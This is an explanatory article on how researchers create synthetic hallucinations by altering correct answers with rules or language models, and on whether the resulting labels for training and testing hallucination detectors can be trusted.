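# Synthetic Hallucinations Made by Altering Correct Answers: How They Are Generated and Whether Their Labels Can Be Trusted

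## What is a synthetic hallucination, and why make one?

In research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement that conflicts with the facts or with the material the model was given, or that the material doesn't support. Models produce hallucinations while trying to answer correctly. Researchers also make synthetic hallucinations on purpose, by taking an answer they assume is correct (the seed answer) and having a rule or a second language model (the synthesis model) put an error into it. They then add the altered answer to a dataset with the label "hallucination". They use these datasets mainly to train and test detectors, which are models or methods that judge whether an answer contains a hallucination. Labeling the altered answers doesn't require anyone to read them, so the method is cheap, but the labels may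 be wrong.

### Wrong by which standard?

Take a customer-support transcript in which a travel agent charges a customer 1,078.84 Canadian dollars for a booking. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, worked with summaries of such transcripts at the travel company Expedia. Three of their sentences, lightly reworded, show the basic distinctions:

- The booking cost 1,078.84 Canadian dollars.
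- The booking cost 899.50 Canadian dollars.
- The booking cost 1,078.84 Canadian dollars, about as much as a new iPhone 14.

The transcript supports the first answer and contradicts the second. The remark about the phone in the third answer may well be true, but it is unsupported because nothing in the transcript confirms or contradicts it.

Faithfulness means agreement with the given source, and factuality means agreement with the world. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a source that says Google was founded in 2001 and a model that answers 1998. The answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the source. To be faithful, the model would have had to give the wrong year, 2001.

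*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early study of the gap. Trained annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by journalists and some by four summarization systems, and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Some additions were correct. In an example outside the annotated set, one system supplied the year 2016 for a London mayoral election, which the article never mentioned. But over 90% of the material that came from outside the article was wrong. Those systems are long obsolete, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The study also found that the journalists' own summaries often contained true details missing from the article, which is still relevant because it means a human-written text can be an unfaithful seed answer.

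Maynez and colleagues called an error "intrinsic" if the system built it from material in the document and "extrinsic" if the material came from elsewhere. Later papers define the terms differently. In the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), intrinsic means that the output contradicts the source and extrinsic means that the source cannot verify it, while *The Map of Misbelief* uses extrinsic for gaps in the model's own knowledge. "Contradicted" and "unsupported" are less ambiguous. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) agrees with those who separate hallucination from factuality, arguing that judging factuality requires an outside authority, while judging hallucination requires only a comparison with the evidence the model was supposed to use. On that view, the iPhone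 remark is a hallucination even if the price is right, although someone who cares only about factuality would accept it.

### What a detector does, and how to score it

A hallucination detector takes a question or task, an answer and often a source to check the answer against. It returns a verdict or a score. The verdict may cover the whole answer or each claim, or mark the hallucinated words. Some detectors also use internal signals from the model that wrote the answer, which requires access to that model.

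A small classifier needs labelled examples to train on, but it runs faster than an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to assess answers without further training. The 223-million-parameter classifier in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (Zhang, Gangal and colleagues, 2024) took 0.20 seconds per answer, while G-Eval, an LLM judge that runs on GPT-4, took 2.79 seconds. The demand for cheap training examples comes largely from small classifiers like this one.

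Suppose a detector reads 1,000 answers, 100 of which contain a hallucination:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a hallucination | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of answers that contain a hallucination (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Recall is the share of those answers that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags (90 of 900, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination (80 of 170, or 47%). F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.59.

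If half of the answers contain a hallucination, the same detector keeps its recall and false alarm rate, but its precision rises to 89% and its F1 to 0.84. A synthetic dataset that pairs every seed answer with one altered answer has this base rate, which is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the time of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reports that 4.8% of real ChatGPT responses from gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% from o3 had at least one major incorrect claim. If the detector kept its recall and false alarm rate on both models, its precision would be about 29% on gpt-5-thinking and 69% on o3.

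Most detectors give each answer a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate. Plotting recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under this curve, AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen answer with a hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it helps in comparing datasets, but it doesn't show whether a user will have to deal with nine false alarms for every eight real errors.

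F1 is hard to compare across datasets because it falls as hallucinations become rarer, even when the detector is no worse. In a dataset where 70% of the answers contain a hallucination, a detector that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.82. Zhang and colleagues ran one detector based on GPT-3.5 over four older datasets and saw its F1 drop from 0.780, on text by models of 2020, to 0.130, on text from late 2023 that came partly from GPT-4. They took this as a sign that the errors of newer models are harder to detect. That may be so, but newer models also tend to make fewer errors, which would lower F1 by itself.

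### Where test errors come from

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of detection benchmarks from October 2026, sort them by "provenance", the way the errors got in.

Natural errors are those a model makes under the intended conditions of the task. Dataset builders collect the model's answers and then look for hallucinations in them, without deciding in advance which errors should occur. This method comes closest to real use, but it gives the builders little control over the number and kind of errors.

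Elicited errors ("semi-natural" in *Mycelium*) are also a model's own mistakes, but someone has deliberately made them likely, for instance by withholding a document that the question depends on. Despite having ChatGPT's traffic to draw on, OpenAI sought out error-prone cases for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) by testing the new model on conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It warns that the resulting error rates should be much higher than those in production.

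Synthetic errors are errors that someone constructs directly. Belikova and Rykov include changes to the evidence as well as to the answer, so altered answers are only one kind of synthetic error. They write that synthesis lets the builder choose the types of error and balance the classes, but that the resulting errors may reflect the method used to make them more than the mistakes models make, so good performance on them may not carry over to real model errors. They warn of this effect but do not measure it.

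### Why not simply collect real errors?

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why they used synthetic hallucinations in HaluCheck, their dataset of about 42,000 pairs of factual and hallucinated examples. They write that natural hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, vary from model to model, and are costly to annotate. A builder who inserts an error knows where it is, because the builder keeps both the original words and the replacement. The builder also knows the error's type, such as a wrong number or an invented detail, and in HaluCheck, how subtle it was meant to be. This helps most with records of AI agents, which work through many steps and tool calls, because an annotator would otherwise have to trace a bad result back to the step where it began. Builders can also generate new examples if the old ones leak into training data.

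Zhang and colleagues used a GPT-4 model from late 2023 and paid about $0.008 per generated response on one dialogue dataset and $0.006 on another. A human annotation for the first dataset cost $0.20, 25 times as much.

The difference in cost is even larger when natural errors are rare. If a model errs in 4.8% of its answers, annotators would have to read about 10,400 answers to find 500 errors, which would cost roughly $2,080 at that price. Generating 500 altered answers would cost $4. This comparison is crude because the error rate and the prices come from different settings. A single annotation is also often not enough. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which agreement between annotators reached 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect, only with twelve annotations per example. However, the price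 of the altered answers doesn't include checking that the edits worked.

Jing and colleagues made synthetic hallucinations because their production data from Expedia contained too few real ones to test on. They had GPT-4o write contradicted and unsupported versions of the sentences. In an appendix, they grant that "organic" hallucinations are more valuable and that the synthetic ones may not follow the same distribution. But they argue that a developer who waits for enough real failures will have nothing to test with at the start, and that software developers routinely invent test cases and edge cases. They add that some of their inserted errors fooled the best judge they tried. For example, GPT-4 gave full marks both to a sentence saying that a card charge *will* be dropped automatically and to the altered version saying that it *will not*.

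As in software testing, an invented case that a detector fails reveals a real weakness, whoever wrote the case. But it doesn't show how often the detector will fail in use, because that depends on which errors models actually make. An invented case can also be hard to detect without resembling those errors. Jing and colleagues found some of their unsupported sentences "extremely humorous". One compares a traveller satisfied with an explanation to Jane Goodall after her research on chimpanzees. A customer-service model seems unlikely to make that mistake unprompted.

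### From word swaps to prompts

The idea is older than chatbots. For FactCC, a detector of factual errors in news summaries, Kryściński and colleagues took single sentences from news articles and changed them by rule. They swapped a name or number for another from the same article, swapped one pronoun for another, or added or removed a "not". They chose these edits after studying the output of summarization systems, whose most common errors involved names, numbers and pronouns. For the correct class, they paraphrased sentences by translating them into another language and back. Each original sentence came from the source article, so it was almost certainly faithful, and the program recorded where each edit was made. However, the survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) points out that rules can hardly simulate every type of error.

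Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, used a language model instead of rules. To build their dataset, HADES, they blanked out words and names in Wikipedia passages and had the model BERT fill the gaps with something other than the original. Some replacements were just as correct as the original, so the researchers paid people to judge which ones were errors. In the early rounds about 90% of the replacements were hallucinations, so labelling all of them as errors would have been wrong about one time in ten. The judging took 71,226 paid tasks at $0.15 each, close to a dollar for every example they kept, which brought back much of the expense that synthesis is supposed to avoid.

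Starting in 2023 with the benchmark HaluEval, researchers prompted a language model to write the whole altered answer. This removed the limits of word-by-word replacement, and many projects also stopped using human judges.

### Training a detector and testing one

Altered answers can be used to train a hallucination detector or to test one, and training tolerates much more error in the data. Kryściński and colleagues trained FactCC on synthetic data but tested it on 503 sentences from real summarization systems, which they had labelled by hand. It reached 74% accuracy with both classes weighted equally, where guessing gives 50%. Two rival models trained on large human-made datasets for related tasks got about 52%. The word swaps in FactCC's training data, whatever their flaws, had therefore taught it something about real errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their synthetic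 data depends on the model that writes it, but they call the issue "not severe" because they use the data for training and not for evaluation.

That excuse does not apply to a test set. If one altered answer in ten is still correct because the edit failed, a perfect detector would rightly pass those answers, but its measured recall would be 90%. If altered answers run longer than seed answers, a detector that merely counts words will score well. Length is then an artefact, a feature that predicts the label only because of how the dataset was made. A later test on natural errors can reveal a fault in the training data, but a fault in the test data directly distorts the published score. The risk is greatest when one recipe produces both sets, since the detector can learn the artefact in training and use it to score well on the test.

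## How is a model prompted to insert an error into a correct answer?

Researchers usually give the synthesis model a correct answer, the material that supports it and a description of the error they want. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) did this 30,000 times with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They took 10,000 correct answers each from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; OpenDialKG, which contains conversations about films, books, sports and music; and a collection of news summaries. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, but later researchers kept much of the prompt when they adapted it.

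### The HaluEval prompt

In the prompt's example, the question is which U.S. highway leads to Zilpo Road and is also called Midland Trail. The supporting text, which Li and colleagues call "knowledge", has two sentences. One describes a nine-mile byway that starts south of Morehead, Kentucky, and is accessible from U.S. Highway 60. The other places Morehead on US 60, the historic Midland Trail, and on Interstate 64. The correct answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the altered answer is U.S. Highway 70.

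The prompt opens by telling ChatGPT to act as a "hallucination answer generator". Given a question, its right answer and the knowledge, ChatGPT must write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". Without seeing the right answer, the model could write it by accident.

Next come four error patterns, each with demonstrations:

- **Factualness:** the answer contradicts the knowledge. The model may also invent information that the knowledge doesn't contain. Highway 70 illustrates this pattern.
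- **Comprehension:** the answer misunderstands the context or intention of the question.
- **Specificity:** the answer is too general or too specific for the question.
- **Inference:** the answer does not follow from the knowledge. The model may reason incorrectly to reach it.

The prompt's last instructions are that the model should try hard to make the answer a hallucination and that the altered answer "can only have about 5 more words" than the right one. The knowledge, question and right answer for a new item follow, with a blank for the altered answer. Five extra words is a lot when the right answer is a single word, as in the HaluEval item where "Conservative" became "Labour Party". A model may also treat the limit as a target and write altered answers that are longer than the right ones.

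The printed prompt lists all four patterns without assigning one to each question, so ChatGPT appears to have chosen which to use. Li and colleagues count 5,102 of the 10,000 altered answers under specificity and only 1,240 under inference. Specificity is also the pattern most likely to fail to introduce an error, because an answer can be too general and still be true. For example, "A highway in Kentucky" would be a true but useless answer to the question about Zilpo Road.

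For variety, Li and colleagues ran the prompt in two ways. In the one-pass variant, they gave ChatGPT the whole instruction at once. In the conversational variant, which they describe only in outline, they gave it the instruction piece by piece, made sure that it had "mastered" each part, and then asked for the altered answer. This produced two candidates for each question, and ChatGPT picked the more plausible one for the dataset. Li and colleagues don't report how the errors from the two variants differed.

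The prompts for the other two tasks have the same structure but different patterns. For conversations, all three patterns replace an entity (a named person, place or work) with one that is very similar, dissimilar, or of a different type. In the demonstration, a user asks who directed *The Dark Knight* and what else he made. The true response names Christopher Nolan, who "also directed insomnia and inception". The altered response changes only the name, to Steven Spielberg, which also makes the statement about the other two films false. Of the 10,000 altered responses, 8,330 use a similar entity. This prompt sets no length limit.

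For news summaries, ChatGPT could write something true that the article doesn't support, invent information, or contradict the article. The first option conflicts with the instruction at the top of the same prompt to write a "factually incorrect" summary. The prompt also illustrates this option with a poor example. The article is about an abandoned chameleon found at Marl Park, and the altered summary says the animal was in "a Cardiff park". The article as printed never mentions Cardiff, so the city is unsupported. But the summary given as the right answer places the chameleon in Cardiff Bay, which the article doesn't mention either, so it is just as unfaithful on that point.

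### One answer altered four ways

An invented example makes it easier to compare the kinds of error. Suppose that the source is this passage:

The Harrow Street library closed for repairs in March 2019 and reopened in June 2021 with a new roof and a children's reading room. The town abolished late fees in the same month. Over the next year, loans of children's books rose by 40%, while loans of adult fiction fell slightly.

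The question is how lending changed after the library reopened. The seed answer is "In the first year, loans of children's books rose by 40%." Here are four altered answers:

- **Contradiction:** In the first year, loans of children's books rose by 14%.
- **Unsupported addition:** In the first year, loans of children's books, mostly picture books, rose by 40%.
- **Overgeneralization:** In the first year, loans of books rose by 40%.
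- **Wrong inference:** In the first year, the new reading room raised loans of children's books by 40%.

The contradiction is false because the passage gives a different figure for the same quantity. A detector has to find one sentence and compare two numbers. This is the same kind of error as the Highway 70 example, and even a crude program that checked whether each number in the answer appeared in the source would catch it.

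The remark about picture books may be true, but it is unfaithful because the passage doesn't say which children's books people borrowed. This time there is no sentence to compare it with, so the detector must check the whole source for support, which is easy with three sentences and much harder with a long report. Checking whether the remark is factual would require the library's records, and the synthesis model made up the detail without information about what they show.

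The overgeneralization uses only words and figures from the passage, so a detector can't catch it by matching words. It has to notice that "children's" is missing and that the claim now covers all books. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao et al., 2026), a benchmark of errors inserted into reviews of scientific papers, uses the term for a claim that starts from accurate information but is too broad for the source to support. The claim here is unsupported, but the passage doesn't strictly rule it out, because total loans could have risen by 40% if people had also borrowed far more non-fiction. Many readers would still call it false.

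This differs from the "too general" answers in HaluEval. "Loans of some books rose" is also more general than the seed answer, but the passage fully supports it. A model told to be "too general" can widen the group that a claim covers, which makes the claim stronger and may leave it unsupported by the source, or it can leave out details, which makes the claim weaker and usually leaves it true. Only the first produces a hallucination. The comprehension pattern has a similar weakness, since "The library got a new roof" misses the point of the question but is true and faithful to the source.

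The wrong inference connects two facts that are in the passage, that the library gained a reading room and that loans of children's books rose. The passage doesn't link them, and the end of late fees in the same month could also explain the rise. A detector that checks facts one by one will find support for both and pass the answer unless it also checks the causal claim. People may also disagree about whether the answer is wrong, since the inference is a reasonable guess that a lenient reader might accept.

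### Whose answer to alter

Most of HaluEval's seed answers were written by people, but hallucination detectors are used on chatbot output. Zhang and colleagues argue that altering human-written text produces errors that don't look like a chatbot's, so they altered chatbot responses instead. Since OpenDialKG contains only conversations between people, they first had GPT-4 play the chatbot and write 2,000 responses. GPT-4 then rewrote the responses, once to introduce hallucinations and once to make them faithful.

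Zhang and colleagues needed the second rewrite because nobody had checked the chatbot's original responses, so they couldn't assume these were correct. They used GPT-4 to produce the example of a correct answer, whereas HaluEval uses the seed answer.

Their hallucination prompt doesn't name any error types. GPT-4 must edit a detail of the response by removing, replacing or adding a short piece of information, so that the result conflicts with the conversation or the knowledge. The error should be hard to spot even for a person who has all the material, and the word count should stay about the same. Although the prompt labels the input "True Response", it also covers responses that already contain a hallucination, which GPT-4 must turn into one that is harder to detect.

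The faithful prompt is based on the opposite assumption, that the response contains a hallucination. GPT-4 may remove or replace information but not add any, and it should keep the original style. The knowledge and conversation must support everything in the result, including common-sense statements. For a second dataset, which has a separate class for responses too vague to be right or wrong, Zhang and colleagues wrote a third prompt for removing every factual statement.

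They tested how much the faithful and hallucinated rewrites each helped by replacing one at a time with the chatbot's original responses. With both kinds of rewrite, their detector reached an F1 of 0.762, averaged over the two classes, on human-labelled responses. F1 fell to 0.683 without the faithful rewrites and to 0.509 without the hallucinated ones. Errors in the original responses are a likely reason for the first drop, because using those responses as faithful examples would teach the detector to accept some hallucinations.

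Lin and colleagues used only human-written text: reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. Because reviewers also make mistakes, the team had a model compare each review with the meta-review, in which a senior reviewer weighs the individual reviews. They altered only reviews whose main points the meta-review clearly adopted. They acknowledge that a meta-review is not an authority on facts. A reviewer can be right about a paper's main weakness and still misquote a number from the paper.

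### Who chooses the error

Without a list of types to follow, GPT-4 inserted some types of error more often than others. Zhang and colleagues sorted 144 of its inserted hallucinations by hand and compared them with those in the chatbot's ordinary responses. Attributes added to an entity, such as a detail about a film, made up 53% of the inserted hallucinations, 54% of the chatbot's own and 44% of HaluEval's. New entities made up 16%, 5% and 37%, respectively. On these two counts, the open-ended prompt came closer than HaluEval to the real mix. However, 31% of the chatbot's own hallucinations fitted none of the named categories, compared with 5% of the inserted ones, so the prompt seems to have missed a good part of the errors that the chatbot makes in practice.

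In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) let the people who run the application choose which errors to insert, which may suit those who already know which errors matter. Each prompt contains one error pattern, with a short description and a single demonstration. The researchers also tell the model in each prompt that it may write "without any constraints", because models trained to be safe may refuse to write falsehoods. They used three patterns to turn 1,000 correct responses into 3,000 altered ones, so altered responses made up three quarters of each dataset.

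The three patterns were an inconsistent entity, irrelevant content and a nonsensical response. All three demonstrations use the same conversation, in which a user wonders what "3x" means in the song title "Yeah 3x". In the correct response, the assistant says that Chris Brown sings the song, that it came out in 2010, and that the assistant isn't sure what "3x" means. The inconsistent-entity response replaces Chris Brown with LeBron James. The irrelevant response explains that 3x means three times in mathematics. It is arguably the only one of the four responses that answers the question. The "nonsensical" response is the correct one with the statement of uncertainty removed. It adds no claim, so if the correct response contains no hallucination, this one doesn't either.

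Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern can be any unwanted behaviour, including some that most people wouldn't call hallucination. That is reasonable for a company building a filter for its own product, but a detector trained on such data learns to recognize bad responses in general, so its score is a weaker measure of hallucination. They also tried having a model work out the patterns from correct responses alone. With no errors to examine, the model could only predict what might go wrong, and it produced five broad headings, such as conversational incoherence and false information.

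Lin and colleagues specified errors in the most detail. They began with nine broad categories from earlier work, including wrong numbers, swapped entities, overgeneralization, reasoning errors and exaggeration. A model split each category into types of error that could occur in a peer review, then split most of those again. For instance, "Number" includes "Year Discrepancy", which includes "Citation Year Substitution". Each type that was not split further has a description, which is also the instruction for inserting that error.

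Three models each built a tree of error types, because a single model might produce odd categories. Lin and colleagues used one tree as the base and kept a type only if at least one of the other trees had a type with a similar meaning. Models then searched about 86,800 pairs of types for overlaps and flagged 434, and human experts decided which to merge. The finished tree has nine categories at the first level, 55 types at the second and 200 at the third. It is still a list of errors that models suggested reviewers might make, and Lin and colleagues note that it may carry those models' biases.

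Qiu and colleagues studied real errors before choosing which kinds to insert for their benchmark HaluCheck (unrelated to the 2025 HaluCheck detector models). They examined factual texts by language models to find which kinds of entity appeared most often in false statements. Numbers and dates stood out, and people and man-made objects were also notably common. The team chose three error patterns for text: attributing something to the wrong entity, changing a number or date, and inventing a detail.

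### Where the error goes

HaluEval's prompt doesn't specify where to put the error, which hardly matters for an answer as short as "U.S. Highway 60". In a long text, the location determines how much a detector must read and whether the error fits the surrounding text.

Lin and colleagues insert errors one sentence at a time, after checking which kinds of error suit the sentence. First, a model tags each review sentence by topic, such as evaluation or clarity. It then screens the sentence against the nine broad error categories. A wrong-number error, for example, requires an explicit number such as "92.4% accuracy", not a word like "several". For each category that passes, the model checks whether the specific error types under it suit the sentence and its topic. From about a million sentences, this process produced 10.1 million templates, each pairing one sentence with one error type.

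When it makes the edit, the model sees only the sentence and the instruction, not the paper under review, and it must leave the rest of the sentence alone as far as possible. Not seeing the paper does little harm with numbers, since nearly any other number will be wrong if the reviewer's was right. Other types of error are riskier. A model given only the seed answer about the library and an instruction to add an unsupported detail might write that the rise came after the library had closed for repairs, which the passage confirms. The new sentence would differ in meaning from the old one but still be correct, and a check that compared only the two sentences would miss this.

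Qiu and colleagues alter whole passages from Wikipedia. Software finds the names, numbers and dates in a passage, and their program samples these at a rate of 10%, 25% or 60%. A model replaces the sampled items and records every change. The prompt also sets how noticeable the changes should be. In an "obvious" case, an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 and based in Tel Aviv becomes a Norwegian one formed in 1985 and based in Reykjavik. In a "subtle" case about a popular song, the record number changes from 20-1637 to 20-1638 and its 29 weeks become 28.

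The subtle passage also has a wrong songwriter, two wrong dates and an invented citation of *Variety* magazine. Each of the six changes is hard to notice, but a detector that classifies the passage as a whole needs to find only one. Finding and correcting all six is much harder. An equivalent edit to the library passage would change the closing date, the reopening date and the 40% together.

Two other parts of the text data are generated differently. For question answering, the model writes both a correct and a hallucinated response from the question, the correct answer and any supporting evidence. For a smaller set, it writes encyclopedia entries about things that don't exist, such as lunar ceremonies in the "Kingdom of Virell", each in the style of a real Wikipedia paragraph. These entries have no seed answer, and a detector can't find the error by comparing a detail with the truth. It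 has to identify the subject as fictional or report uncertainty.

The agent half of HaluCheck starts from records of AI agents at work, with their plans, tool calls and tool results. The synthesis model changes one turn and then updates the later turns to fit, since an agent that misreads something will usually act on the mistake. The total number of turns stays the same. Qiu and colleagues insert three types of error:

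- **Planning:** the agent invents a premise and acts on it.
- **Tool use:** the agent calls the wrong tool or gives it the wrong inputs.
- **Perception:** the tool returns the right result and the agent misreports it.

In one perception case, a database returns an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports it as 8. The database's output stays in the record, so a detector can find the contradiction by comparing the two turns. To locate where the error began, the detector must also distinguish the first wrong turn from later ones that repeat the error.

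Planning errors are less clear-cut. In one example, the original agent plans to look up the films of an actor named Rob Jenkins. The altered agent reasons that he is Australian, so it should check Australian science fiction first, and then searches for "Rob Jenkins movies". The new reasoning is unsupported, but it's debatable whether an odd search priority is a hallucination, especially when the search is much the same as the one originally planned.

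### How the altered answer should sound

A model that writes a whole new response tends to use its own style, which becomes an artefact if the correct responses come from people. Xie and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a description of the correct responses' style to the prompt.

Their datasets were too large for anyone to read through, so they had Claude 3 Sonnet read them in batches. For each batch, it listed features of the responses and explained them. A second prompt had it merge the lists, also in batches, until only a handful of features remained. The final list for OpenDialKG has six features, including short and informal responses, contractions, and references to what the user said. The list for a set of film recommendations has eight, including personal opinions and occasional jokes.

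Some of these features concern content more than style. The OpenDialKG list also includes being factual and admitting gaps in knowledge. A model can't follow that description while naming LeBron James as the singer of "Yeah 3x". Xie and colleagues anticipated such conflicts and told the model to prioritize the error pattern whenever a style guideline contradicts it. Separate tests are needed to show whether matching the style in this way stops detectors from taking shortcuts.

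A small edit needs much less guidance about style. If the model only changes 40% to 14%, the sentence keeps its original tone and length. The single-sentence edits in HalluPeer and the entity replacements in HaluCheck have this advantage. The advantage is smaller for invented details, which add words, and for wrong inferences, which often require the model to rewrite the sentence.

### What each design fixes in advance

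| Design | Starting text | Error type | Location | Style | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, questions | Answer from a dataset | Four patterns on offer | Open | "Plausible" | Up to about five extra words |
| Zhang and colleagues, hallucinated version | Chatbot's own response | Open | One detail, which the model picks | Open | Similar word count |
| Xie and colleagues | Response from a dataset | One pattern per prompt | Open | List of extracted features | Only through the style list |
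| Lin and colleagues | Sentence from a human review | One type from the tree | One sentence | Rest of the sentence stays | No set limit, but a small edit |
| Qiu and colleagues, Wikipedia | Encyclopedia passage | Replaced entities, sometimes invented details | Sampled names, numbers and dates | Rest of the passage stays | Depends on the edits |

Choosing the error type in advance lets a dataset's builder report results for each type and make sure that rare types appear, but it makes the mix of errors artificial. Xie and colleagues generate the same number of altered responses for every pattern and acknowledge that the real frequencies may be very different. Zhang and colleagues leave the type open, which avoids imposing a mix, but the builder then has to sort the results by hand to find out which errors the dataset contains.

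Specifying where the error goes lets researchers test whether a detector can locate it, but it also favours errors that fit into a short stretch of text. Lin and colleagues suspect that single-sentence edits may not reproduce errors that build up gradually or involve more complex reasoning. In the library example, an answer might describe each change in lending accurately but give so much weight to the children's books that readers think all lending had boomed. No single sentence would be wrong, and a method that alters one sentence at a time couldn't produce such an answer.

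Every newer design leaves the wording of the falsehood to the synthesis model. A builder can ask for a wrong highway, a subtle change of date or an unsupported conclusion, but the model generates the specific highway, date or conclusion. Its output therefore also determines how hard the error is to spot and, when it invents a detail, whether that detail happens to be true. In FactCC, the older word-swapping method, a program took the wrong name or number from elsewhere in the same article.

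## How are the altered answers selected and checked?

A synthesis model doesn't always follow its prompt. It may insert an error so obvious that any detector would catch it, or change the wording and leave the answer correct. Most builders therefore add a filtering step. Papers often use "filtering" for both selection, which picks the altered answer that is hardest to recognize as wrong, and verification, which confirms that the answer is wrong. The two can conflict, because choosing answers that are hard to recognize as wrong favors those that are still correct.

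### HaluEval's choice between two candidates

For each HaluEval question, ChatGPT wrote two altered answers and then chose one. Li and colleagues wanted the candidate that was "the most plausible and closest to the right answer", but their prompt told ChatGPT to act as an "answer judge" and select "the best and correct answer without hallucination". In the prompt's demonstration, the options are U.S. Highway 60 and U.S. Highway 70, and the choice is Highway 60, the true answer. For a new question, both options are altered answers, so a model trying to pick the correct answer should choose the option closest to it.

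The selection prompt works if both candidates are false. If one is still correct, a judge following the prompt should choose it. In the library example, where loans of children's books rose by 40%, suppose the candidates are "rose by 14%" and "rose by two fifths". The second means the same as the seed answer, so a competent judge will pick it, and it will enter the dataset labelled as a hallucination.

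ChatGPT cannot reject both candidates. Under the prompt, it "MUST select an answer", taking the better one if both are incorrect and either one if they are the same. It gets the supporting text but not the right answer to the new question. The filters for conversations and summaries have the same design.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their altered answers still need quality control, but they describe no human check of the 30,000 answers. They did use hired labellers for another part of HaluEval, where three people read each of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses.

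### How selection multiplies failed edits

Let *e* be the chance that an altered answer is still correct, and *k* the number of candidates for each question. Suppose that the candidates fail independently and that the filter always prefers a correct answer. The survivor is then wrong, as its label says, only if all *k* candidates are wrong, which has probability (1 − *e*)^*k*. The share of survivors with a false label is therefore:

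1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*

| Chance that one candidate is still correct | 1 candidate | 2 candidates | 3 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.75% | 14.3% | 22.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 41.0% |

If 5% of candidates have false labels, a filter that chooses between two independent candidates nearly doubles that share in the worst case, and one that chooses among five more than quadruples it. In practice, two attempts by one model at the same question probably tend to fail together, for instance because the question is hard to answer wrongly. If they always failed together, the share would stay at 5% whichever candidate the filter chose.

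The filter may also fail to pick the correct candidate. With two candidates, let *e* be the chance that an edit fails and leaves an answer correct, and let *q* be the chance that the filter picks the correct candidate when the other is wrong. The share of false labels is then *e*² + 2*e*(1 − *e*)*q*. For *e* = 5%, the share is 9.75% if *q* is 1, and 5% if the filter picks at random. If the filter had instead always selected a wrong answer when there was one, the share would be 0.25%, so this step could have removed nearly all the failed edits.

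ChatGPT's *q* was probably well below 1. When Li and colleagues asked it to tell right answers from altered ones, it was correct 49% of the time on questions, no better than guessing, and 69% of the time on conversations. That test was harder than the filter's task, because its altered answers had already survived selection and it apparently left out the supporting text. In *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific answers from Reddit, GPT-4o picked the correct one of two answers 60% of the time.

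Both models are now old. A stronger judge would identify the correct candidate more often, so *q* would move closer to 1. HaluEval's filter should therefore favour failed edits more strongly if it is rerun with a better model, although a better synthesis model may also produce fewer of them.

### Scores instead of a choice

Xie and colleagues had the synthesis model write three candidates for each error pattern. The same model then rated the candidates from 1 to 10 and explained its ratings, and they kept the candidate with the highest score. They preferred scores to a direct choice because a model choosing between answers tends to favour one position in the list. In a side-by-side test by Wang and colleagues, for example, Llama-3.3-70B had an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 0.39, averaged over the two classes. Always choosing the same position would give 50% and 0.33.

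Unlike HaluEval's filter, Xie and colleagues' judge does check for errors. It gives each response a single score, which is higher the more hallucinated and the more plausible the response is, but the prompt doesn't say how to weigh the two criteria. A perfectly plausible response with no error could score 6 and be chosen over a blatant falsehood that scores 5. There is also no minimum score, so even if all three candidates are unsuitable, the highest-scoring one goes into the dataset.

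The judge's input includes the conversation and the candidates but not the correct response. In the "Yeah 3x" example, the correct response names Chris Brown as the singer, but the conversation never mentions him and lists the song among Calvin Harris's works. The judge has to rely on what it learned in training to identify Chris Brown as right and LeBron James as wrong.

Xie and colleagues assess the finished datasets partly by how closely the altered responses resemble the correct ones, and count greater similarity as higher quality. This makes sense as a test of style but would be misleading as a test of the labels, because a response resembles the correct one more when the edit fails to introduce an error than when it succeeds.

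### Difficulty measured by other models

*MedHallu* (2025), a benchmark of altered answers to medical questions, rates difficulty and checks correctness in separate steps. To rate difficulty, several language models judge each altered answer. It counts as hard if all of them accept it as accurate, medium if more than one but not all do, and easy if only one does. To check correctness, a smaller model estimates whether the altered answer and the true answer entail each other, meaning that each must be true if the other is. If they do, the edit has not changed the meaning. This check also uses a prompted language model.

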